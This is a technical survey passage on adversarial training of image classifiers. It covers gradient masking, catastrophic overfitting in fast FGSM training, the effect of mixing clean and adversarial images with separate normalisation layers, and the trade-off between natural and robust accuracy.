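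Kurakin and colleagues recommend testing with one-step attacks that don't use the true label, such as those that use the network's predicted class instead. Label leaking also disappeared under iterative attacks, probably because their perturbations are more varied. But predicted labels worked badly for training. A network trained on FGSM examples built from them scored 43.2% under ordinary FGSM at ε = 2, barely above the 40.7% of a network with no adversarial training. Training with steps towards the least likely class or a random class gave a much better combination of natural and one-step accuracy, which is why the main ImageNet network used the least likely class.

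### Training that weakens the attack

Even with the true label removed from the attack, the 74% overstated the model's robustness. Tramèr and colleagues showed why by examining the ImageNet network that Kurakin and colleagues had trained.

One-step training can lower its loss by making the gradient misleading instead of making the network robust. Suppose the loss dips slightly over the first 0.001 of movement in some direction and then climbs steeply. The gradient at the original image then points the opposite way, so FGSM takes its full step away from the adversarial example and reaches a harmless image.

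Adding the natural loss does not prevent this failure. A network with misleading gradients can still classify clean images perfectly, so the mixed loss (1 − a) · L(θ, x, y) + a · L(θ, x + δ₁(θ), y) can be close to zero for any adversarial share a. Here δ₁(θ) is the perturbation that a one-step attack computes from parameters θ. The natural loss does not cause the failure either, since Tramèr and colleagues state their argument for one-step adversarial loss alone.

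On 1,000 test images, the one-step attack reached on average 19% of the loss that a strong iterative attack found on an ordinary Inception v3 network, and 7% on the mixed-loss network. The average cosine similarity between the one-step and iterative perturbations, which is 1 for identical directions and 0 for perpendicular ones, fell from 0.13 to 0.02. The mixed-loss network's loss surface had become sharply curved close to the image. It had not simply become flat, since its average gradient was larger than the ordinary network's (0.17 against 0.10).

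A small change to the attack exposes this. Tramèr and colleagues used half the perturbation budget for a random step, which moves the image out of the curved region, and the other half for a single gradient step. The table gives accuracies at ε = 16, converted from the error rates they report.

| Attack | Network trained on natural loss | Network trained on mixed loss |
|---|---|---|
| One gradient step | 30.4% | 73.4% |
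| One gradient step, computed on Inception v4 | 56.2% | 63.7% |
| Random step, then one gradient step | 20.0% | 35.2% |
| Two gradient steps | 13.7% | 41.7% |
| Worst of 20 transferred attacks | 48.8% | 59.2% |

A random first step helped the attacker more than a first step along the gradient when the target was the mixed-loss network. Tramèr and colleagues conclude that the network's local gradients are worse than random directions for finding adversarial examples. Transferred attacks better measure the protection that training gave against an attacker without access to the parameters. Under the most damaging transferred attack, the mixed loss raised accuracy by about 10 points, compared with 43 points under the direct one-step attack.

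Tramèr and colleagues proposed a remedy, ensemble adversarial training, that helps to separate the effect of the attack from the effect of the mixing. Some of the adversarial examples are computed on other, already trained networks, so the network in training can't weaken them by distorting its own gradients. Half of each batch still consists of clean images. This change raised the loss reached by the one-step attack from 7% of the loss found by the iterative attack to 13% or 18%, depending on which other networks supplied examples. Accuracy under the worst transferred attack rose from 59.2% to about 66%, while natural accuracy fell by about 2 points. Much of the gradient masking therefore came from computing a weak attack on the network in training, and it could be reduced without removing clean images. But white-box attacks with a random first step or several steps still succeeded about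 as often as before, so these networks were more robust only to transferred attacks.

*Reinforcement Learning Disrupts Gradient-Based Adversarial Optimization* (Zou, Singelée and colleagues, 2026) found the same combination of strong white-box scores and weak resistance to transfer in image classifiers that were rewarded for correct guesses instead of trained to minimise cross-entropy. A small network's accuracy under PGD on CIFAR-10 rose from 5% to 56% without adversarial training, but adversarial examples computed on ordinary networks still fooled it. A high PGD score can therefore also reflect gradient masking.

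### Catastrophic overfitting

If clean images were the main reason for the failures on ImageNet, one-step training should work without them. In *Fast is better than free*, Wong, Rice and Kolter (2020) trained networks on CIFAR-10 with adversarial images only and attacked them with 50-step PGD at ε = 8/255, using ten random starts.

| Attack in training (a = 1) | Natural accuracy | Accuracy under PGD |
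|---|---|---|
| FGSM from the original image | 85.18% | 0.00% |
| The same, stopped before the collapse | 71.14% | 38.86% |
| FGSM from a random start, step 8/255 | 85.32% | 44.01% |
| FGSM from a random start, step 10/255 | 83.81% | 46.06% |
| FGSM from a random start, step 16/255 | 86.05% | 0.00% |
| PGD with seven steps | 82.46% | 50.69% |

A network trained only on adversarial images made with FGSM from the original image had no measurable robustness. Starting FGSM from a random point inside the budget raised accuracy under PGD to 44%. The adversarial share was 1 in every row, so only the attack and the stopping time can account for the differences. Mądry and colleagues had reported 46% on CIFAR-10 with PGD training, but they had changed both the attack and the mixture relative to the earlier recipes.

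Wong and colleagues call the collapse catastrophic overfitting. The network first becomes moderately robust. Then, within a couple of epochs (passes through the training data), its accuracy under PGD falls to zero even on the training images, while accuracy under FGSM stays high. They recommend checking one small batch with a five-step PGD attack after each epoch and stopping training when accuracy suddenly drops.

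Their ImageNet results also give a more realistic idea of how much natural accuracy a model loses when it is trained to be robust. A ResNet-50 trained on FGSM examples with random starts had 43.43% accuracy under PGD at ε = 2/255 and 60.90% natural accuracy. The mixed-loss Inception network of Kurakin and colleagues had 29.1% accuracy under a weaker attack at the same ε and 77.4% natural accuracy. These results are only roughly comparable because the architectures differ. Still, the mixed-loss network's drop of only 0.8 points in natural accuracy looks less impressive when the robustness it gained was mostly confined to one-step attacks.

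#### Why does the collapse happen?

Wong and colleagues suspected that training collapsed because the perturbations lacked variety. FGSM from the original image changes each pixel by exactly ε up or down, or not at all, so training never includes intermediate changes. A step of 16/255 from a random start also pushes every pixel to the edge of the allowed range, which would explain the second collapse in the table. But these perturbations are also longer, so this experiment doesn't show whether their length or their lack of variety caused the collapse.

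Andriushchenko and Flammarion (2020), in *Understanding and Improving Fast Adversarial Training*, tested the variety explanation with a modified form of PGD training. It reached 50.64% robust accuracy, against 50.48% for ordinary PGD training, and they concluded that variety is not crucial. They argue that a random start helps because it shortens the final perturbation on average, and FGSM's linear approximation of the loss is more accurate over shorter distances. They also found that random starts no longer prevent the collapse at larger ε, as one would expect from this explanation.

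A random start may only postpone the collapse. *Prior-Guided Adversarial Initialization for Fast Adversarial Training* (Jia, Zhang and colleagues, 2022) reports it at about epoch 70 with a random start and epoch 20 without one. *Towards Understanding Fast Adversarial Training* (2020) presents evidence that the key is recovering from the collapse. Training used FGSM without random starts but switched to PGD for a few batches whenever the collapse began, and the network repeatedly regained its robustness.

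Pan (2026), in *Catastrophic Overfitting is Weight Drift the Training Loss Cannot See*, followed the event in finer detail. Accuracy under ten-step PGD fell from 45% to 0.5% between one epoch and the next. In a run with frequent checkpoints, accuracy under PGD dropped from 44% to 11% over 100 batches, while natural accuracy rose from 73% to 80%. The cosine similarity between the FGSM and PGD directions fell from 0.82 to zero. Pan then moved the network's parameters gradually from a robust running average to their collapsed values. The training loss changed by at most 7.5% along the way, so it gave training almost no signal to go back, even though the network lost about 70% or more of its robustness.

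Pan observes that after the collapse, the training attack does practically nothing, and the network is in effect training on clean data. The two terms of a mixed loss would then be almost equal, so their weighted sum would be close to the natural loss whatever the adversarial share, and raising that share would not make the attack effective again.

Results with Pan's own training loss suggest that a clean term doesn't prevent the collapse either. This loss is related but not identical to the mixed loss. It applies cross-entropy to clean images and penalizes differences between clean and adversarial logits. Two of four runs on CIFAR-10 collapsed. Pan then added a rule that resets the parameters to their running average when accuracy under PGD on held-out images drops sharply, and none of four runs collapsed. With so few runs, Pan calculates that the true collapse rate could still be as high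 as 53%.

#### Where the problem stands in 2025 and 2026

One-step training can now nearly match PGD training on the standard benchmarks, but its stability still depends on the details. *FastAT Benchmark* (Pan and Yao, 2026) compared more than twenty fast methods using the same architectures and training settings, with no extra data. Pan uses these results as baselines for a one-step method. On CIFAR-10 at ε = 8/255, plain FGSM training scored 37.28% under AutoAttack at its best checkpoint, and PGD training scored 44.33%. PGD training with averaged parameters scored 50.49%, and Pan's method scored 50.45%. On CIFAR-100, Pan's method scored 27.15% and averaged PGD training 26.90%.

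*SORA* (2026) groups the existing remedies by strategy, including added noise and step sizes that adapt during training. Training still collapses with some of the newer ones. *Catastrophic Overfitting, Entropy Gap and Participation Ratio* (2025) proposes an attack step that works without added noise, but reports that training with it collapsed late on CIFAR-100 at one setting. Stability also depends on whether training starts from a pretrained network. *Are Fast Methods Stable in Adversarially Robust Transfer Learning?* (2025) finds that FGSM remains stable up to about ε = 12 on the 0 to 255 scale when fine-tuning adjusts only a small set of a pretrained network's parameters. A ResNet-50 trained from scratch collapsed at ε = 8.

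Researchers have not settled on one explanation. *Unveiling the Backdoor Mechanism Hidden Behind Catastrophic Overfitting in Fast Adversarial Training* (2026) compares the collapse to a backdoor attack, in which a network learns to respond to a planted pattern instead of the image's content. In the collapse, the training perturbation serves as the pattern. This resembles label leaking, where the network also learns to use regularities in the attack. The backdoor explanation is compatible with Pan's account, which describes how the parameters move rather than what the network has learned to recognise.

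### Robustness beyond the training perturbation

Even without gradient masking, training can be expected to protect only against perturbations like those it used. The networks that Kurakin and colleagues trained at a single ε resisted only perturbations of that size. A truly robust network would also resist smaller ones, so failure at smaller ε suggests that the network had adapted to the perturbations produced by a particular one-step attack. A network may fail at larger ε simply because the training objective does not cover it. Tramèr and colleagues cite earlier work in which an attacker evaded a network trained on small perturbations by transferring larger ones.

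Even a model trained only on PGD adversarial examples can lose accuracy when the type of perturbation changes. Tramèr and colleagues tested the MNIST network of Mądry and colleagues by rotating each digit 20 degrees and then running an iterative maximum-norm attack. Accuracy was 65%, and it fell below 50% when they also flipped five random pixels per image. With rotation alone, the error was under 5%. The network failed because the set of perturbations permitted in training was too narrow. Neither a weak training attack nor mixing can explain the result, since the network was trained on strong attacks and no clean images.

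MNIST makes robustness in the maximum norm look easier than it is, because its images allow a shortcut that photographs do not. More than 80% of the pixels in an average digit are exactly black or white, and only 6% have values between 0.2 and 0.8. Rounding every pixel to black or white therefore removes most perturbations up to ε = 0.3. Tramèr and colleagues applied this rounding to the inputs of a network trained without adversarial examples and got at most 11.4% error under an iterative attack.

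One way to broaden the training is to put attacks of several strengths into each batch. In *Curriculum Adversarial Training*, Cai, Du and colleagues (2018) started with clean images, then used PGD with one step, two steps and so on, dividing the same total budget among the steps each time. Used on its own, this sequence caused forgetting. On SVHN, a dataset of photographed house numbers, a network's accuracy against six-step PGD was nearly 100% after training on seven steps but below 10% after training on nine.

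To prevent forgetting, Cai and colleagues filled each batch with equal numbers of examples from every strength so far, including zero steps. The loss is

Σᵢ αᵢ · L(θ, PGDᵢ(x), y), with αᵢ = 1/(l + 1) for i = 0, 1, …, l

where PGDᵢ takes i steps and l is the current maximum. This is a mixed loss whose adversarial part combines several attacks, and its adversarial share is l/(l + 1). At the seven steps used for CIFAR-10, that gives a = 0.875. For a ResNet-50, accuracy against all strengths up to seven rose from 67.48% to 73.36%. On SVHN, with a maximum of ten steps, it rose from 10.72% to 79.02%.

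But the protection did not extend beyond the attack strengths used in training. Accuracy on CIFAR-10 fell to 2.85% when Cai and colleagues counted an image as correct only if the network also resisted PGD with up to 100 steps, a separate optimisation-based attack and transferred examples. A network can overfit to a multi-step attack even when it is trained without clean images. In one of their SVHN runs, a network trained only on ten-step PGD scored 88% against ten steps, 9% against 50 and 5% against 100.

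Cai and colleagues raised the 2.85% to 65.93% by rounding each pixel to one of 16 levels before classifying the image. This result warrants more caution than the others, because rounding has a slope of zero almost everywhere, so it can mask gradients. They also note that earlier researchers had easily broken rounding when it was the only defence.

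## Does keeping clean examples in training weaken robustness to strong attacks?

Keeping clean examples in training can weaken robustness to strong attacks, sometimes severely. In the most direct comparison on ImageNet, a network trained on equal parts natural and adversarial loss was about half as robust to a 2,000-step attack as one trained on adversarial loss alone, but it looked better under a ten-step attack. Later experiments kept the clean images and recovered the lost robustness by giving the network a few separate parameters for each kind of input.

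### Training without the natural loss

Mądry and colleagues dropped the natural loss because a low worst-case loss guarantees a low loss on every permitted input, including the unaltered image. The guarantee holds only if PGD comes close to the true worst case. To check this, they restarted PGD about 100,000 times from random points. The attacks ended at many different points, but their losses were very similar, with no extreme outliers.

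The table gives the accuracy of their networks, which they trained with 40 PGD steps on MNIST and seven on CIFAR-10.

| Attack | MNIST, ε = 0.3 | CIFAR-10, ε = 8/255 |
|---|---|---|
| None | 98.8% | 87.3% |
| FGSM | 95.6% | 56.1% |
| PGD with as many steps as in training | 93.2% | 50.0% |
| Strongest PGD attack tried | 89.3% | 45.8% |

The strongest PGD attack used 100 steps and 20 restarts on MNIST, and 20 steps on CIFAR-10. The CIFAR-10 architecture reached 95.2% natural accuracy when trained on clean images, and robust training lowered this by about eight points. Robustness also required large networks. The smallest MNIST networks could classify digits when trained on clean images, but under PGD training they predicted the same class for every image.

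None of these experiments combined PGD with clean images, so they don't show whether dropping the natural loss helped.

### The comparison on ImageNet

Xie and Yuille (2019), in *Intriguing properties of adversarial training at scale*, varied the number of clean images and kept the attack fixed. They trained ResNet-152, a 152-layer image classifier, with ε = 16 on the 0 to 255 scale. The training attack took 30 PGD steps towards a randomly chosen class. The test attack worked the same way but took up to 2,000 steps.

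Their baseline paired every clean image with its adversarial version, so the adversarial share was 0.5. They then removed some clean images and kept all the adversarial ones. The shares in the table hold if all remaining images have equal weight.

| Clean images kept | Share a | Natural accuracy | 10 steps | 100 steps | 500 steps | 2,000 steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 0.50 | 78.0% | 56.2% | 35.6% | 26.6% | 20.9% |
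| 80% | 0.56 | 77.4% | 56.8% | 39.6% | 28.7% | 20.3% |
| 60% | 0.63 | 75.5% | 54.6% | 40.3% | 23.5% | 15.3% |
| 40% | 0.71 | 73.9% | 54.1% | 40.2% | 33.6% | 29.1% |
| 20% | 0.83 | 68.0% | 54.6% | 40.6% | 34.6% | 32.1% |
| 0% | 1 | 62.3% | 52.5% | 41.7% | 39.6% | 39.2% |

Training on only adversarial images instead of an equal mix of clean and adversarial ones raised accuracy under the 2,000-step attack from 20.9% to 39.2%, but lowered natural accuracy by 15.7 points. Only the all-adversarial network's accuracy levelled off as the attack grew longer. It fell by 0.4 points between 500 and 2,000 steps, while the equal mix's accuracy fell by 5.7 points and was still falling. The equal mix's true robust accuracy may therefore be well below 20.9%.

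Against a ten-step attack the order was reversed, with robust accuracy of 56.2% for the equal mix and 52.5% for all-adversarial training. An evaluator who ran only that attack would have judged the mix better on both natural and robust accuracy.

Robustness fell to 15.3% when 60% of the clean images were left, and improved only when more were removed. Each setting has only one result, so the dip could be due to chance.

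Xie and Yuille also varied the number of steps in the training attack. The next table gives accuracy under 2,000 steps.

| Steps in training | Equal mix (a = 0.5) | All-adversarial (a = 1) |
|---|---|---|
| 30 | 20.9% | 39.2% |
| 20 | 13.6% | 38.2% |
| 10 | 3.2% | 36.8% |
| 5 | 0.0% | 35.9% |

Combining clean images with a weak training attack reduced robustness by more than the sum of their separate effects. Cutting the training attack from 30 steps to five lowered robust accuracy by only 3.3 points when training used no clean images. When training included clean images, the same cut removed all measurable robustness to strong attacks, although the network still scored 41.5% under a ten-step attack.

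Kurakin and colleagues saw no clear gain in robustness from making more than half of each batch adversarial. Their finding is compatible with these results because they trained and tested on the same one-step attack, and in Xie and Yuille's experiment even ten steps were too few to show the harm from clean images.

The second table may also help explain why Kurakin and colleagues gained nothing from training on iterative examples. If they kept half of each batch clean, as in their standard recipe, the clean images may have undermined training on the stronger attack. Mądry and colleagues trained on a multi-step attack without clean images and got robust networks.

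### One mean and variance for two kinds of input

Xie and Yuille blamed batch normalisation. In each channel of a layer, meaning the output of one learned filter, it uses the current batch's mean μ and standard deviation σ to turn each value v into

γ · (v − μ) / σ + β

The scale γ and the offset β are learned. At test time the layer has no training batch to average over, so it uses running averages of μ and σ from training.

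The two-distribution hypothesis is that clean and adversarial images produce differently distributed values inside the network, so a single mean and variance fit neither. Suppose a channel averages 1 on clean images and 3 on adversarial ones, both with a variance of 1. An equal mix has a mean of 2 and a variance of 2. After normalisation, the clean values centre on −0.7 and the adversarial values on 0.7, whereas normalising them separately would centre both on 0.

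To test this, Xie and Yuille gave the network separate batch normalisation layers for clean and adversarial images and shared all other layers. Using the adversarial set, the network reached 38.3% accuracy against a 2,000-step attack, close to the 39.2% from all-adversarial training, and its accuracy levelled off in the same way. Natural accuracy with the clean set was 79.3%, slightly above the 78.9% of a network trained only on clean images.

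They also replaced batch normalisation with group normalisation, which computes a mean and variance for each group of channels within a single image. This prevents clean and adversarial images from affecting each other's statistics. The network reached 39.0% accuracy against a 2,000-step attack. Its accuracy on clean images was 67.5%, compared with 62.3% for training only on adversarial images. In this test, keeping the clean images raised clean accuracy by five points with almost no loss of robustness.

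Normalisation also affected networks trained without clean images. Xie and Yuille noticed that batch variances still differed from the running averages late in training. When they used the running averages for the last ten epochs, the robust accuracy of all-adversarial training rose from 39.2% to 42.2%.

They reported exceptions in which an ordinary mix stayed robust, including ImageNet with ε = 8 and, according to other researchers they cited, small datasets such as CIFAR-10. The CIFAR-10 exception disappears under AutoAttack. *Towards Understanding Dual BN In Hybrid Adversarial Training* (Zhang, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) reports that a ResNet-18 trained on an equal mix at ε = 8/255 scored 49.75% under ten-step PGD but only 7.03% under AutoAttack. Such a large gap suggests gradient masking.

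### Are the statistics really to blame?

A second set of normalisation layers adds both separate statistics (μ and σ) and separate learned scales and offsets (γ and β). Xie and Yuille changed both at once. Zhang and colleagues tested each separately on CIFAR-10, using the values for adversarial inputs at test time.

| Separate for clean and adversarial inputs | Natural accuracy, ε = 8/255 | AutoAttack, ε = 8/255 | AutoAttack, ε = 16/255 |
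|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 88.06% | 7.03% | 0.48% |
| Statistics only | 85.49% | 42.96% | 10.64% |
| Scales and offsets only | 81.86% | 44.63% | 23.43% |
| Both | 82.77% | 46.19% | 23.14% |

Separate scales and offsets recovered nearly all the robustness at both budgets, even though the statistics still came from the mixture. Separate statistics did nearly as well at the smaller budget but recovered less than half as much at the larger one.

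Another of their experiments is harder to reconcile with the two-distribution hypothesis. They normalised adversarial images with the mean and variance of clean images, and clean images with those of adversarial images. At ε = 16/255, robust accuracy under AutoAttack was 22.40%, against 22.51% without the swap. If adversarial images can use the statistics of clean images without harm, a mean and variance halfway between the clean and adversarial values should not badly damage robustness.

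Zhang and colleagues also found a flaw in the evidence for two distributions. Xie and Yuille had observed large differences between the running statistics of the two sets of layers. But each set had its own scales and offsets, which alter the values that reach later layers. When Zhang and colleagues passed clean and adversarial images through the same scales and offsets, the statistics were close. The remaining gap was about as large as the gap between clean images and images with random noise of the same size.

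*Revisiting adapters with adversarial training* (Rebuffi, Croce and Gowal, 2022) had reached a similar conclusion with ResNet-50 networks trained on ImageNet using the mixed loss with ε = 4/255. With shared parameters, robust accuracy fell to almost zero by the end of training. This happened with batch normalisation and also with group and layer normalisation, which compute their statistics within each image. Separate scales and offsets restored robustness in all three cases.

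The group normalisation result contradicts Xie and Yuille's. Rebuffi and colleagues attribute this to the choice of attack. Xie and Yuille's attack had to push an image towards one randomly chosen class out of 1,000, whereas an untargeted attack succeeds with any wrong class, so a network can look robust to the first and fail against the second. But Rebuffi and colleagues also trained with only two PGD steps, while Xie and Yuille used 30. An ordinary mix is very sensitive to that number, so group normalisation might still work with a stronger training attack.

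#### Vision transformers

Vision transformers provide a further test because they normally have no batch normalisation. They cut an image into patches, represent each patch as a vector called a token, and let the tokens exchange information in every layer. An additional learned vector, the classification token, also takes part.

Rebuffi and colleagues trained a vision transformer with 86 million parameters on the mixed loss, and it had no robustness. They then used separate classification tokens for clean and adversarial images and shared all other parameters, which added only 768 parameters. With the adversarial token, the network had 49.87% accuracy under 40-step PGD at ε = 4/255, close to the result of all-adversarial training. With the clean token, it had 83.56% accuracy on natural images, 0.92 points more than a network trained only on clean images.

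Batch normalisation can't be the whole explanation, because a network without it failed in the same way. Even with two tokens, a strong training attack was necessary. When Rebuffi and colleagues trained with one-step attacks, the network had no robustness with its adversarial token, and its natural accuracy fell by more than one percentage point. They suspect catastrophic overfitting was the cause.

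Zhang and colleagues propose that training on the mixed loss involves two tasks, natural accuracy and robustness, and that the network needs some separate parameters for each. This fits the success of remedies as different as separate scales and separate tokens. But it doesn't explain why a network without separate parameters keeps its natural accuracy and loses nearly all its robustness, rather than losing some of each.

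### Choosing the parameters at test time

Separate parameters are hard to use in practice because nobody can tell at test time whether an attacker has altered an image, and therefore which set it needs. A network can have high natural accuracy with one set and high robust accuracy with the other, but a user who must choose one set does not get both.

Xie and Yuille's network had 64.4% natural accuracy when it used the adversarial layers for every image, only two points more than all-adversarial training gave. Using the clean layers for every image removes the protection. In Zhang and colleagues' CIFAR-10 experiments at ε = 8/255, a network with separate layers had 94.91% natural accuracy using its clean layers, but 0.10% accuracy under AutoAttack.

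Blending the two sets of layers doesn't solve the problem either. Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2022), in *Removing Batch Normalization Boosts Adversarial Training*, tried different blends in a ResNet-26 on ImageNet at ε = 8. With 90% of the weight on the adversarial layers, the network scored 57.08% on clean images and 6.27% under one of AutoAttack's PGD variants. With all the weight on the clean layers, it scored 69.71% on clean images and 0% under the same attack.

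Zhang and colleagues report a partial exception. When only the statistics were separate for clean and adversarial examples, using one set or the other made little difference to robustness at ε = 8/255. With the clean statistics, the network scored 42.95% under AutoAttack and 89.22% on clean images, so a user could apply them to every input. At ε = 16/255, the network had no robustness with the clean statistics.

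#### AdvProp: mixing for natural accuracy

The choice is easy if natural accuracy is the only goal. *Adversarial Examples Improve Image Recognition* (Xie, Tan and colleagues, 2019) introduced separate layers for this purpose in its AdvProp method. AdvProp adds the natural and adversarial losses with equal weight (a = 0.5) and discards the adversarial layers after training.

On ImageNet, AdvProp raised the natural accuracy of a ResNet-152 from 79.0% to 79.8%, while an ordinary mix lowered it to 77.0%. EfficientNet-B7, a larger and more accurate network, improved from 84.5% to 85.2% with AdvProp. Its gain was larger on ImageNet-A, a collection of unaltered images that classifiers tend to get wrong, where its accuracy rose from 37.7% to 44.7%.

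Adversarial training can therefore act as a useful regulariser on ImageNet, where Kurakin and colleagues had found only a loss of accuracy on clean images. Separate batch normalisation layers aren't always necessary for this. Without them, EfficientNet-B7 trained on a mix of clean and adversarial images reached 85.1% accuracy, 0.1 points below AdvProp. Xie and colleagues attribute this to the stronger network and a much smaller perturbation budget, 4 instead of 16. These gains in ordinary image recognition don't imply resistance to an attacker.

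#### Removing normalisation

Wang and colleagues avoided the choice by removing the normalisation layers. Their method, NoFrost, standardises the network's weights instead of its activations, so one set of parameters handles every image. They trained it on an equal mix of clean examples and adversarial examples generated with ten-step PGD at ε = 8. The table gives results for ResNet-50 on ImageNet.

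| Training | Natural accuracy | AutoAttack |
|---|---|---|
| Clean images only, batch normalisation | 76.06% | 0.00% |
| Equal mix, batch normalisation | 59.28% | 6.23% |
| Equal mix, no normalisation | 74.06% | 9.36% |

Removing normalisation recovered most of the lost natural accuracy, but robustness remained low. The improvement looked larger under PGD, where robust accuracy rose from 13.57% to about 23%. Even the 9.36% measured with AutoAttack may be too high, because Wang and colleagues used a fast version that runs only two of its four attacks. Their main comparison also doesn't include a network trained only on adversarial images, so it doesn't show how much the clean images still reduce robustness.

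With the ordinary mix, natural accuracy was much lower in Wang and colleagues' experiment (59.28%) than in Xie and Yuille's (78.0%), although Wang and colleagues used half the perturbation budget. A likely reason is that they trained against untargeted attacks, which are harder to resist.

#### Separate layers during training only

Another option is to give clean images their own normalisation layers only during training, and use the adversarial layers for every image at test time. Waseda, Chang and Echizen (2024) do this in *Rethinking Invariance Regularization in Adversarial Training to Improve Robustness-Accuracy Trade-off*. Xie and Yuille's network could be run in the same way, but its natural accuracy was then low. Waseda and colleagues add a penalty that pulls the network's internal representations of a clean image and its adversarial version together.

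To isolate the effect of separate normalisation layers, one experiment compared networks trained with the same penalty and either shared or separate normalisation. The perturbation budget was 8/255.

| Network and dataset | Natural accuracy, shared → separate | AutoAttack, shared → separate |
|---|---|---|
| ResNet-18, CIFAR-10 | 82.93% → 84.35% | 46.50% → 47.96% |
| WideResNet-34-10, CIFAR-10 | 86.25% → 87.13% | 41.17% → 47.31% |
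| ResNet-18, CIFAR-100 | 60.23% → 62.41% | 19.66% → 22.45% |
| WideResNet-34-10, CIFAR-100 | 61.70% → 62.72% | 20.72% → 24.32% |

Separate layers improved both accuracies in all four cases, and nobody has to choose between the layers at test time. But most of the robustness was already present with shared layers. The ResNet-18 with shared layers scored 46.50% under AutoAttack on CIFAR-10, whereas Zhang and colleagues measured 7.03% for the same architecture trained on an ordinary mix. The training settings differ in other ways, but the size of the gap suggests that the penalty prevents much of the harm from keeping clean images.

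## Can a fixed coefficient give the best balance between natural and robust accuracy?

Even when clean images no longer ruin a network's robustness, someone still has to choose the adversarial share a before training. In theory, a weighted sum of two losses can miss some of the best compromises between them, whatever the share. Nobody has shown convincingly that this happens in real networks. The main evidence comes from Conflict-Aware Adversarial Training, a method whose robust accuracy under AutoAttack is less than half its robust accuracy under PGD.

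### What a different share buys

In *Robustness May Be at Odds with Accuracy*, Tsipras, Santurkar and colleagues (2018) compared three mixes of natural and adversarial loss on small datasets. They trained and tested against PGD at the same perturbation budget.

| Dataset and ε | Natural accuracy, a = 0 | a = 0.5 | a = 1 | Robust accuracy, a = 0.5 | a = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, 0.1 | 99.31% | 99.43% | 99.36% | 95.29% | 95.05% |
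| MNIST, 0.3 | 99.31% | 99.17% | 97.37% | 89.51% | 89.92% |
| CIFAR-10, 2/255 | 92.20% | 90.13% | 89.64% | 69.10% | 69.92% |
| CIFAR-10, 4/255 | 92.20% | 88.27% | 86.54% | 55.60% | 57.79% |
| CIFAR-10, 8/255 | 92.20% | 84.72% | 79.57% | 37.56% | 41.93% |

On CIFAR-10 at the largest budget, moving from all-adversarial training to an equal mix raised natural accuracy by 5.2 points and lowered robust accuracy by 4.4 points. The trade-off was much better on MNIST at ε = 0.3, where natural accuracy rose by 1.8 points and robust accuracy fell by 0.4. But PGD can overstate the robustness of the equal mix, as Zhang and colleagues found with AutoAttack, so including clean images may reduce robust accuracy by more than this table shows.

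### A dataset where the trade-off is unavoidable

Tsipras and colleagues also constructed a dataset in which no classifier can be both very accurate and robust, even with unlimited training data. Each input has one strong feature, d weak features and a label y that is either +1 or −1. The strong feature equals y with probability p, say 0.95, and −y otherwise. Each weak feature comes from a normal distribution with mean ηy and standard deviation 1, where η is small.

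A single weak feature is almost useless, but the average of all of them predicts the label well. With d = 10,000 and η = 0.03, the average has a mean of 0.03y and a standard deviation of 0.01, so its sign gives the right label about 99.9% of the time. An attacker who can change each feature by up to 2η = 0.06 can shift every weak feature towards the wrong class, which moves the mean to −0.03y and reduces the classifier's accuracy to about 0.1%. The strong feature is always +1 or −1, so a shift of 0.06 can't change its sign. A classifier that uses only this feature is 95% accurate with or without the attack.

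No classifier can do well on both natural and robust accuracy. When an input's strong feature is correct, the attack makes the input look exactly like an unaltered input from the other class whose strong feature is wrong. The classifier must give both the same label, so it gets one of them wrong. Inputs with a wrong strong feature make up only 5% of the data, so getting them all right raises natural accuracy by five points but lowers robust accuracy by 95 points. In general, a classifier with natural error e has a robust accuracy of at most e · p/(1 − p), which is 19e here. At 99% natural accuracy the limit is 19%, and at 96% it is 76%.

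Suppose training on this dataset could directly minimise a weighted sum of the two error rates, with the adversarial share a as the weight on adversarial error and 1 − a as the weight on natural error. Following the weak features instead of the strong one lowers the natural error by 0.05 and raises the adversarial error by 0.95. This reduces the weighted sum only if 0.05(1 − a) > 0.95a, or a < 0.05. Every share above 0.05 therefore gives the same robust classifier, and every share below 0.05 gives one with no robustness.

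### Is the trade-off inherent in real images?

Raghunathan, Xie and colleagues (2020), in *Understanding and Mitigating the Tradeoff Between Robustness and Accuracy*, doubt that photographs resemble this dataset. People can't see the perturbations researchers normally allow, so they already classify photographs both accurately and robustly. Tsipras and colleagues had anticipated this reply, pointing out that networks beat people on some benchmarks, perhaps by using brittle features that people ignore. Robust training would stop networks from using those features, even if a better classifier exists in principle.

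Another explanation is that the models are too simple to be both accurate and robust. *On the tradeoff between robustness and geometric accuracy in adversarial training* (2026) attributes this view to Nakkiran. Raghunathan and colleagues object that deep networks are flexible enough to fit even random labels. They attribute the tradeoff to limited data, and use a small linear model to show how adding correct data can make predictions worse.

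Suppose the true parameters are (1, 0, 1), and the only training input is (0, 0, 1). This input fixes the third parameter at 1 and leaves the others free. If the learner picks the smallest parameters that fit, it gets (0, 0, 1). Adding the input (1, 1, 0) with its correct target forces the first two parameters to sum to 1, so the smallest solution becomes (0.5, 0.5, 1). The first parameter is now closer to its true value, but the second, which was correct, is off by 0.5. If test inputs have a variance of 1 along the first coordinate and 9 along the second, the mean squared error rises from 1 to 2.5. With enough varied data, only the true parameters would fit, and the added input would no longer increase the error.

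Their CIFAR-10 experiments fit this account, since adversarial training reduced natural accuracy less as they added labelled images. Tsipras and colleagues, however, found that adversarial training improved natural accuracy when there were few examples, especially on MNIST, and reduced it when there were many. Both findings can hold. Raghunathan and colleagues cite a proof by Min and colleagues that the gap in natural accuracy first widens with more data and then closes if the attacker is weak, but never closes if the attacker is strong.

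If a lack of data limits natural and robust accuracy, more data should improve both. Raghunathan and colleagues tested this with robust self-training, in which an ordinary network labels 500,000 unlabelled images and a second network trains robustly on these and the original training set. With a WideResNet-28-10 at ε = 8/255, natural accuracy was 91.8%, against 87.3% for ordinary PGD training, and accuracy under a 20-step attack was 58.5%, against 45.8%. A network trained on the natural loss alone still had higher natural accuracy, at 95.2%, so the extra images shrank the trade-off without removing it. They did improve both accuracies, whereas changing the share of each loss would only move along the trade-off, raising one accuracy while lowering the other.

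*Robustness and Accuracy Could Be Reconcilable by (Proper) Definition* (2022) attributes the trade-off between natural and robust accuracy to the usual definition of robustness. The min-max objective trains the model to predict the original label for every altered image within the budget. Suppose the true probability of "cat" is 0.9 for one image and 0.6 for a slightly altered version. A model that gave exactly these probabilities would not be optimal under this objective, which favours a higher probability for the altered image. The paper proposes a self-consistent robust error, which compares the model's prediction for the altered image with the true probabilities for that same image. A model that always matches the true probabilities then also has the lowest robust error. But nobody knows the true probabilities for real photographs, so training has to approximate them.

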